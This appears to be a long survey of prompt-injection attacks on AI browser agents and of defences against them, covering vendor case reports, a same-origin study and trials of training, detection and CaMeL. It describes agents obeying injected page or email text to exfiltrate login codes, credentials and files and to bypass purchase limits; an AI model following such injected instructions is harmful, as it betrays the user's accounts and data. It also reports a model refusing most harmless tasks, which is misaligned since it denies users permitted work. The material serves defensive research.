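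A case report needs only one successful attack to show that a real product can fail with its usual safeguards in place, which a test on a mock application can't show. It doesn't give an attack success rate, because researchers seldom say how many attempts failed. A demonstration video would look the same whether the browser followed the injected instructions once in 50 attempts or every time. Researchers also have little reason to write up a product they couldn't break.

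### Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a browser from the search company Perplexity, with an assistant that can read pages and act on them. Brave, a rival browser company, examined it in July 2025 while building similar abilities into its own assistant, Leo. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that began when a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page. The assistant followed instructions in a comment that any Reddit user could have posted. It obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code from the user's Gmail, and sent both to the attacker. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account without any further action by the user.

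Brave reported the flaw in Comet to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix within two days, but Brave found the fix incomplete the day after. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, although a successful retest shows only that the attacks the tester tried no longer work. Brave disclosed the flaw publicly a week later. Further testing then showed that Comet was still open to this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

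Brave published two more cases that October. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib report that Comet followed instructions that were barely visible to a person in a screenshot the user had asked about. Fellou, a smaller browser, showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. It sent a page's text to its model whenever the user asked it to go to that page, so the user didn't have to request a summary.

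Perplexity had 20 days' notice of the screenshot flaw before publication, and Fellou had two months' notice of its own flaw. Brave's timeline lists no fix for either flaw, and Willison said at the time that it wasn't clear whether the companies had done anything.

### The separation between websites

Chaikin and Sahib argue that attacks like these make the same-origin policy useless. This rule, which browsers have had since 1995, stops one website from reading or changing another, so a person can have a hostile page open in one tab and a bank account in the next. It also applies when one site's page is embedded in another's, as many advertisements are.

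A browser agent can get around the rule because it acts for the user, who is entitled to see both sites. If instructions on the hostile page redirect the agent, it can read the bank's page and send what it finds to the attacker. The browser doesn't block this because the two sites never communicate directly.

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington tested how well seven AI browsers keep sites apart (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, presented in April 2026). Each test page named different animals that a fictional Alice liked, so an agent's answer about which animals she liked showed which pages it had read. They counted an agent as able to do something if it succeeded once, and repeated failed requests at least three times. The table shows some of the results and lists OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in two modes.

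| Browser | Reads another site's embedded page | Reads another site's tab | Reads hidden passwords as typed | Enters text for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | No | After switching to Agent Mode |
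| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four can read another site's embedded page and type text, which together are enough to steal data from that page. "No" means the agent didn't perform the action in the tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner often couldn't tell whether the software made the action impossible or the model had declined, and a model that declines once may not decline every time.

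University of Washington researchers completed a data theft only against Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version of the attack, a page took information from another site's page embedded in it. In a second version, the embedded page took information from the page around it, which the researchers compare to an advertisement on an email site reading the user's messages. The second version matters more in practice, because sites with private data often block other sites from embedding their pages, which makes the first harder to use.

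Claude, Gemini and Comet had the access an attacker would need, but the researchers tried only a simple injection, and it failed on all three. Each refused to carry out the instructions on a test page, even though the user had told it to do whatever the page specified. In these browsers, the separation between sites therefore depends on how well a model resists injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner regard that as a large step back from a rule that the browser enforces itself.

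Some agents also mixed information from different sites in their memory. Late in the experiments, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawn from earlier pages and conversations. This required no injected instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry that a false telephone number from a fake bank site could enter an agent's memory in the same way, and that the agent might later give it to the user as the bank's real number.

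Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly fair because the Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection, but the finding about what the agents can reach doesn't depend on the injection. The university says Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond.

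The paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers for now. The Roesner and Kohlbrenner website advises only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, because it can run its own code on any page. But Claude refused the instructions that Atlas followed. Of the seven, Claude could probably do the most harm once hijacked, while Atlas seems the easiest to redirect.

### LayerX's test of six tools

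In June 2026 the security company LayerX reported an attack that worked on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user asked each agent to play a puzzle game on a web page, and the page presented stealing login details as part of the game. All six agents copied the details from a code repository on GitHub, where the user was logged in, and gave them to the attacker.

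In LayerX's controlled test, the login details were in a harmless text file, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, gives saved passwords and session cookies as examples of the stolen data, which goes further than LayerX's own account.

The attack worked on all six tools, but LayerX doesn't say how many times it ran the attack on each. Some may have resisted several attempts before one succeeded, so the attack success rate could be below 100 percent. The user also had to visit the attacker's page and ask the agent to play, which people presumably do less often than they ask for a summary. Still, the tools come from six different companies, so the weakness is unlikely to be one vendor's programming mistake.

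LayerX reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, that Anthropic tried to patch its extension but failed, that Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and that the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. LayerX contacted Anthropic in late January 2026 and the other five companies in October 2025, so every vendor had nearly five months or longer before the findings became public. Mascellino's magazine also contacted the vendors, but its article contains no reply from them.

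### Zenity's attacks on five browsers

The broadest demonstrations came from the security company Zenity, which presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft Edge at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Zenity calls these attacks PleaseFix.

Ordinary requests triggered these attacks. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a user who asks Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which is hostile. The attacker gets the contents of the inbox, access to every file in the user's Google Drive, and control of the user's Slack and X accounts. In another demonstration, a user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. Atlas instead sends phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In a variant, it orders Amazon goods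 to the attacker's address, although OpenAI had restricted it from completing purchases.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that a meeting invitation led Comet to read files on the user's computer and hand over a password manager's entire vault. Attacks through Comet and Gemini also gave the attacker control of the machine, and one through Edge corrupted a database.

Zenity describes the attacks as "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't click on anything hostile. In the Claude, Atlas and Comet examples above, the user still had to give the agent a task that brought it to the attacker's text, such as reading email or opening a post.

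Zenity reported the Claude attacks to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label companies generally use for reports they don't intend to treat as bugs. OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report it received in January. SecurityWeek says both sets of flaws were still unpatched in August. Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity got past the block twice and reported the bypasses too.

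Zenity attacked the Chrome extension, while Anthropic's July browser test used Claude Cowork with auto mode on. Zenity's results therefore don't contradict the zero success rate in Anthropic's test. Zenity also published no comparable success rate, and neither company has reported testing whether the same attacks work in Cowork.

### Meta's Muse

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that works through its user's online accounts and can buy things. Its designers assumed that an attacker might hijack the agent and tried to limit the damage. Each user's agent runs on its own cloud computer, where a program called Sentinel is supposed to check everything that leaves. The agent is not supposed to have access to the passwords for connected accounts.

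On 20 November the security company NebuSec published an attack on this arrangement, as reported in The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse and Access* (2026). A hostile page that the agent opened could copy and alter the user's past conversations and stored memories without Muse showing a request for approval. By combining this with flaws in Muse's built-in browser and in Linux, the researchers took full control of the user's cloud computer, including Sentinel and the stored passwords.

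The attacks didn't reach the underlying server or other users' machines, so the outermost barrier held. That matters a great deal to Meta, whose worst outcome would be a single page that exposed every user, but it is less reassuring for the person whose agent opened the page.

NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every weakness before publication, within eleven weeks of the launch. Meta has not confirmed this or commented. The Hacker News report doesn't make clear how much of the attack relied on instructions to the model and how much on ordinary software flaws, so the Muse attack is weaker evidence about prompt injection than the earlier cases. It does show that attackers can use a hijacked agent to start a conventional break-in.

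### Logged-in accounts and requests for approval

In the Comet, LayerX and Zenity demonstrations, the attacker didn't need the user's password to begin, because the agent was already working in accounts the user had logged into. Every browser in the University of Washington study could read pages as the logged-in user sees them, though Atlas in Agent Mode did so only after the user had chosen that setting. Without this access, an assistant couldn't summarise someone's email or change a booking.

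LayerX and Brave both want the browser to ask the user before an agent does something sensitive. LayerX believes that a simple question before the agent copied data from GitHub would have stopped the attack it demonstrated. Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that vendors can rely on such requests. They cite studies from 2007 to 2010 which found that people often failed to notice or act on computer warnings, and that frequent requests made them less careful. Those studies predate AI browsers, and none of the case reports tested whether ordinary users read an agent's requests for approval.

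The demonstrations offer only limited evidence on whether asking the user for approval stops these attacks. Claude for Chrome once asked Roesner and Kohlbrenner whether it should follow an embedded page's instruction to alter the page around it, even though they had switched on the setting that lets it act without asking. It followed the instruction once they agreed. Zenity says that its attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks before acting. A request for approval can't help if the harmful step doesn't trigger one, or if the user approves a step that looks harmless.

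### Bugs and design choices

Many of these disputes concern whether the behaviour is a bug. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* credits OpenAI with taking security seriously and says the attack needed no software flaw, because Atlas used only the abilities OpenAI had given it. A company whose bug programme covers broken code can reasonably call such a report out of scope. Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, also calls the loss of browser protections "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but blames vendors for making those choices.

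The classification makes little difference to the user, because the stolen data is the same, but for the vendor it affects who has to fix the problem. An engineer can repair a faulty program without changing what the product is for. But customers want an agent that reads one site and acts on another, so a complete fix might remove that feature. In the University of Washington study, Firefox AI Mode was both the least risky browser and the least capable.

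Vendors can still act quickly when a report identifies a specific attack route. Mozilla confirmed the Tabstack flaw a day after Brave reported it in May 2026, and Brave later checked the fix. OpenAI fixed the LayerX attack in Atlas but had not fixed Zenity's by August. OpenAI hasn't published its reasons, but perhaps it could block the deceptive game without restricting what Atlas does for its users.

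### Who publishes the reports

Most of these researchers work for companies with a commercial interest in the findings. Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing a rival assistant. Zenity's page on its findings ends with an offer to demonstrate the company's own protection. Akamai, which has acquired LayerX, sells controls that restrict what AI browsers can do in a workplace. The University of Washington study was not tied to a product, but gifts from Microsoft, one of the vendors tested, partly funded it. The study still reported that Microsoft's Edge was the only browser whose agent freely read tabs from different sites.

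A commercial interest gives companies a reason to choose dramatic examples, invent memorable names and report successful attacks without mentioning failed attempts. Their demonstrations can still be accurate, and Perplexity's and Mozilla's acknowledgements support Brave's accounts.

It also affects which products appear. Comet appears in both of Brave's 2025 reports and in those by the University of Washington, LayerX and Zenity, more than any other browser here. Comet may be easier to attack, or researchers may have chosen it only because it was early and well known. To find out which browser is safest, someone would have to run the same attacks on all of them, with the same user requests and permissions, and publish the failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

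## Trials of defences that train the model or screen what it reads

Patching one reported attack on a browser does not stop the next one, so developers also want defences that work against injections nobody has reported yet. Some defences mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Others train the model to ignore instructions in such text, or run a detector over each page before the model reads it. These methods do not restrict what the agent can do, so a trial has to measure both how many attacks they stop and how much ordinary work they disrupt.

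### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a method from Microsoft, alters the text of a page so that the model can recognise it as outside material. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, so that "the old mill" becomes "the^old^mill". Encoding converts the text to a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each version, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

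The trial used 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple injection, which asked the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, telling it to ignore instructions in them made almost no difference to the attack success rate. Delimiting roughly halved the rate. Datamarking cut it from about 50 percent to 3.1 percent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding.

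Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made mistakes decoding the text, but GPT-4 did well on most of the tests with encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against delimiting because better methods are just as easy to use, and they warn that an attacker who learned the developer's instructions could easily defeat it.

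Google later tested spotlighting on Gemini 2.0 against harder attacks, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Three automated attackers tried to steal a passport number through a shared calendar event. Against the unprotected model, their best texts succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time. With spotlighting on, texts prepared against the unprotected model succeeded 13, 18 and 75 percent of the time, depending on the attacker. Most of this protection disappeared when the attackers prepared their texts against the protected model, and the rates rose to 65, 82 and 82 percent.

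### Training the model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Real operating systems reserve their most sensitive functions for trusted code. The paper proposes training models to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The first version had three levels of authority and used GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels.

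Outsiders can't easily test the method because OpenAI hasn't released the training code. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tried one simple handwritten attack on GPT-4o-mini, which was reportedly trained with this method, and the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time. They couldn't run their stronger attacks, which need access to a model's parameters. A low success rate for one simple attack is weak evidence that the method works, especially since *WASP*'s injections often diverted o1, which had similar training.

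StruQ, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, puts the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input, with reserved markers between them. It then trains the model to respond to the real instruction when the data contains a stray one. In the SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a model can give so many different responses that making the right one more likely does little to make the attacker's preferred one less likely.

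SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. If the real instruction asks for a translation and the text to translate also contains a question about the capital of France, the preferred response is the translation and the rejected response is "Paris". A short program can build thousands of such examples without human labelling, by taking any public collection of instructions and answers and copying an instruction from one entry into the data of another.

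The training then minimises this quantity for each example:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(good) / p₀(good) ) − log( p(bad) / p₀(bad) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1 in the trial, sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls when the good response becomes more likely than it was, or when the bad one becomes less likely. Comparing with the original model helps keep training from changing the model more than necessary. In a test on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the bad response to −140, and SecAlign lowered it to −300.

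The main trial used two small open-weight models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and 208 tasks that each contained an injected instruction to output a fixed word. Without a defence, the strongest automated attacks, which had full access to each model, succeeded 89 percent of the time on Mistral and 97 percent on Llama. StruQ reduced these rates to 27 and 45 percent, and SecAlign reduced them to 1 and 8 percent. Handwritten attacks succeeded more than half the time without a defence, but never against SecAlign. When a language model scored the quality of ordinary answers, SecAlign did not lower the scores, but StruQ lowered Llama's by about 4.5 points.

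Those tasks involved no tools and needed only one answer, so they did not reveal that SecAlign can make a model much less useful as an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested it as an agent. Its utility on *WASP*'s web tasks fell from 62.2 to 45.9 percent. SecAlign's training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model sometimes gave an empty response.

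The new recipe puts about half of the stray instructions at the beginning. It also uses training responses written by the original model, so the model doesn't learn another model's style. The table gives the results for the 70B model, in percent.

| Test | Measure | Original model | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent | Attacks that succeeded | 53.8 | 0.5 |
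| *WASP* | Agent diverted | 20.2 | 1.2 |
| *WASP* | Attacker's goal completed | 2.4 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | User's tasks completed | 59.8 | 84.5 |
| *WASP* | User's tasks completed | 62.2 | 59.5 |

The rise in completed AgentDojo tasks is surprising because the training examples contained no agent tasks. The original model may have handled that test's format badly. The placement of the stray instructions had a large effect. With all of them at the end and the rest of the new recipe unchanged, the model completed only 15.5 percent of the AgentDojo tasks. It followed no injections in that test, so measuring security alone would have missed the drop in completed tasks.

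### Google's hardening of Gemini

Google trained Gemini 2.5 differently. Its researchers generated a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools and held private data. They then used automated attacks to generate many thousands of successful injections. For each one, they produced a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on those responses. They also used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good behaviour.

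To test the result, the attackers prepared new texts against Gemini 2.5 itself. Each rate is the percentage of simulated conversations in which an attacker stole the passport number with its best text. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
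| Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

The success rate fell by an average of about 47 percentage points across the six comparisons, which Shi and colleagues describe as an average reduction of about 47 percent. Much of that fall comes from Beam Search, which adds strings of odd tokens to its texts. A real attacker would choose the method that works best. The highest success rate among the methods fell by 46 points for email but only 5 for the calendar, so against such an attacker the training carried over poorly to a tool it hadn't covered.

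Google also tested both models on 1,799 prompts containing old attacks made for Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested only these attacks. Anthropic's September browser test also reused older attacks, so it may overestimate robustness too.

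Google supports its claim that the training did no noticeable harm by noting that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. But Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways, and a general improvement could have hidden a small loss from the training. It could also have hidden some of the training's benefit. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater ability made it easier to attack with ordinary sentences, because models that follow instructions better sometimes follow injected ones better too.

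### Detectors in front of the model

A detector scores each page before the model reads it. If the score passes a threshold, the software can withhold the page, warn the user or run a further check. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages. Anthropic's probes inspect fetched text at the same stage.

Injections are hard to detect in web pages because the pages are full of harmless instructions, hidden form fields and code comments. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 14,719 pages that includes such distractions. The team, which includes researchers from Perplexity, modelled the pages on what a working browser agent had read. More than 20 detectors averaged 90.2 percent accuracy on pages with no distractions and 81.2 percent on pages with three. Accuracy here is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of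 clean pages passed. The detectors averaged 84.9 percent on blunt orders and 74.6 percent on injections worded like normal page text. They were also better at finding injections hidden in the page's code than those in plain view.

The team trained its own detector, also called BrowseSafe. Perplexity's *BrowseSafe-Bench*, the page that accompanies the data, reports that the detector caught 84.1 percent of attacks and that 97.8 percent of its alerts were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught about 80 percent when Perplexity used it as a detector with thinking on. eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that researchers at the security company Lasso got past BrowseSafe 36 percent of the time after a few hours' work with standard techniques.

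In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *BrowseSafe++*, with 38,675 injections, most of them from real websites that a browser agent had visited. They made two copies of each page, one with the injection and one without, so a detector couldn't score well just by learning which topics attackers prefer. They trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to score the attacked copy higher than the clean one. The table compares it with general models on HTML pages, in percent. The shares of attacks caught are approximations calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

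| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 4.0 |

The small detector also costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models. But it was trained on injections from the same collection, an advantage the others didn't have, and it did worse on other page formats. When the software had converted the page to Markdown, a simple text format, the detector caught about 94 percent of attacks and flagged 7.4 percent of clean pages. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 0.9 percent but lowered the share of attacks caught to about 84 percent.

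Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack when asked to classify it. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about a fifth of the pages. This is a good argument for making detection a separate step, because a model carrying out a task doesn't reliably ignore injections it can recognise.

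### Why most alerts are false

A detector that rarely errs can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because injections are rare. If a share π of pages contains an injection, and the detector flags a share r of those pages and a share f of clean ones, then the share of its alerts that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard's detection rate r is about 0.98 and its false-positive rate f is 0.0135. Half of the test pages contained an injection, so nearly 99 percent of its alerts in the test were correct.

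Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains an injection and an agent reads a million pages. The detector catches 98 of the 100 injections. It also flags 1.35 percent of the 999,900 clean pages, which is about 13,500 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, about eight injected pages per million, the detector would raise around 1,700 false alarms for each injection it caught.

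If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, a user whose agent reads 100 pages a day would see more than one false alarm a day and a real injection about every three months. People who get that many false warnings will probably stop reading them. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one clean page in 10,000, a false-alarm rate nearly 140 times lower than the one measured.

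The example may be too pessimistic, because the clean pages in the test are copies of pages that had attracted an injection, and ordinary pages may set off the detector less often. But the way Chen and colleagues gathered their data suggests that the problem is real. They started with 1.09 million pages flagged by an existing detector or a list of suspicious phrases. Three language models, voting twice each, confirmed an injection on only 5.3 percent of them, though the first filters were deliberately broad and the vote may have missed some attacks.

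False alarms add a little expense and delay if the software sends flagged pages to a slower, more careful check. If it blocks those pages outright, the agent can't finish some of its work.

### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. They report that attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

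The twelve defences included all three kinds described here. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta's SecAlign model, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with adaptive ones. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tested. Attacks got past three of the four detectors more than 90 percent of the time, and past the fourth 71 percent of the time.

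The low attack success rates in the original trials therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defence or don't prepare for it. The SecAlign paper went further than most by running automated attacks on the finished model with full access to its parameters. Even those results were a poor guide to what a stronger attacker could do to the later Meta model, whose place in Gray Swan's contest had also suggested that it was vulnerable.

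Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that takes. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested each defence alone, so their attack success rates are a poor guide to how often a user would meet a successful attack. They also warn against using the rates to rank the defences. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude copies of a few dozen texts, and any of these defences would probably stop many of them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

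An adaptive test can also make a defence look too good. In Google's trials on Gemini 2.0, attackers who practised against the defence did worse than those who hadn't in 8 of 24 comparisons. One classifier let through 68 percent of one attacker's earlier texts, but at most 15 percent of the texts that any attacker prepared against it. Shi and colleagues think that some defences give the attacker's program confusing feedback without being any harder to beat. A developer should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

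### What an imperfect layer is worth

*BrowseSafe++* reports the first test of its new detector against an adaptive attacker. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the injection found on the real page and revising it after every failure. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The figures are percentages of tasks.

| Measure | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
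|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9 | 60.4 |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6 | 84.2 |
| Task completed when there was no attack | 97.9 | 91.2 |

The detector stopped about two thirds of the original injections that would have worked, but about a tenth of the attacks when the attacker had 64 attempts. It also blocked clean pages, which kept the agent from completing nearly 7 percent of its ordinary tasks. The choice of model made a bigger difference than the detector. Without any detector, the same attacker succeeded within 64 attempts on 30.7 percent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.2 percent against GPT-5.5. For attacks that had to make the agent change something, for example by sending a message, the rate was 7.9 percent against Sonnet 5 and 82.1 percent against the unprotected Flash-Lite.

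Shi and colleagues argue that imperfect layers of defence are still worthwhile, because several together make an attack more expensive and easier to notice. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed search as 64. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on what each attempt costs. Google's researchers could produce a highly effective attack text against the unprotected Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. If the cost rose in the same proportion, it would still be under $18, and the attacker could use the text on many victims.

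Extra attempts matter more when each one risks detection. The first row of the table may be more realistic than the third for an attacker who can only leave text on a web page and wait.

Defences can also work better together than alone. After training, Gemini 2.5 still fell to the strongest calendar attack 94.6 percent of the time. Adding a warning after the retrieved text, which told the model not to reveal private information, cut this to 6.2 percent. With the same warning, the attack succeeded 10.8 percent of the time against the older Gemini 2.0, which lacked the training, so most of the gain came from the warning. The warning's drawback is that a user may want the agent to share private information, such as giving a passport number to an airline.

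*Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues against relying on detection, because it lowers the odds of a successful attack without ruling out any kind of attack, and even a very low failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can use someone's email or bank account. This objection is weaker for an assistant that only summarises public pages, where more failures are acceptable and a cheap detector may be enough.

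Of the eight defences that Google tried on Gemini 2.0, the best performer was a second model that sees only the user's request and the agent's response, not the web page, and judges whether the response plausibly follows from the request. Adaptive attacks got past it at most 3.0 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that their test may overstate how well classifiers like this one work, because each attack needed just one extra action unrelated to the user's request.

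## Trials of defences that restrict what an agent can do

Developers can limit the damage from prompt injections even if some will always succeed. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, because training, marking and detection only make a language model less likely to mistake data for instructions. He concludes that developers should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and should restrict those tools with ordinary code. For example, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

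Results from recent models give critics of this argument some support. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 without any added defence, and none succeeded. However, the attacks were a fixed set, and the paper warns against treating this result as evidence of general robustness. In Anthropic's browser tests, the company's auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5. Auto mode also limits actions, but it uses a classifier to do so, and David C prefers safeguards that don't depend on a language model.

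Developers have reason to limit what an agent can do because nobody can yet show that a model will withstand an attacker who keeps adapting. This holds even if prompt injection turns out to be fixable. But developers can only find out through trials how much useful work the limits will prevent.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes an agent's commands before any untrusted data arrives, roughly as parameterised queries do for a database. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" design, in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted text.

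Suppose a user asks an agent to find the organiser's email address on a conference website and send the organiser a travel receipt. The planning model sees this request and a description of the available tools, but never the website. It writes a short program:

```
page = open_page(conference_site)
address = ask_reader("Find the organiser's email address", page)
receipt = find_file("travel receipt")
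send_email(to=address, attachment=receipt)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the page and passes it to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter stores that answer as the address and records that it came from an untrusted page. It also records who may read the receipt. Before it sends the email, it checks these records against a security policy.

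An instruction on the page to forward the user's whole mailbox would fail because the program has no such step. The instruction could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that in the dual LLM design, the agent would then send the receipt to the attacker. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL can catch this because its policy checks whether the address came from the page. CaMeL can then block the email or ask the user to approve it.

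### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text can't add an action to the program, though it can influence which existing branch runs. The policies add a second guarantee by restricting where data can go, but that guarantee is only as good as the policies.

CaMeL does not guarantee that an answer is true. If the user asks for a summary of a page, an injection can make the reading model write a false one, and the user will receive it. An injection can also change the wording of an email that the program would have sent anyway. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect a user who pastes hostile text into it.

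CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as one requiring an agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, extends CaMeL to check the whole program before it runs, so the agent doesn't discover a violation partway through the work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal analysis of agents and information flow, also reports holes in CaMeL's defences. A guarantee about a design therefore still depends on complete rules and a correct implementation.

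### Results on AgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents. They applied CaMeL to each agent separately and set no security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
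| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 |

The few attacks that still succeeded were at the boundaries between agents, which the original design doesn't cover. An extended version that separates instructions from data across those boundaries stopped all of them.

CaMeL made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate test of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for those two. The pattern was similar on the AgentDojo tasks, though Fable 5's results are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no injection present. Peters-Gill and colleagues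 suspect that it refused because it recognised a test built around prompt injection.

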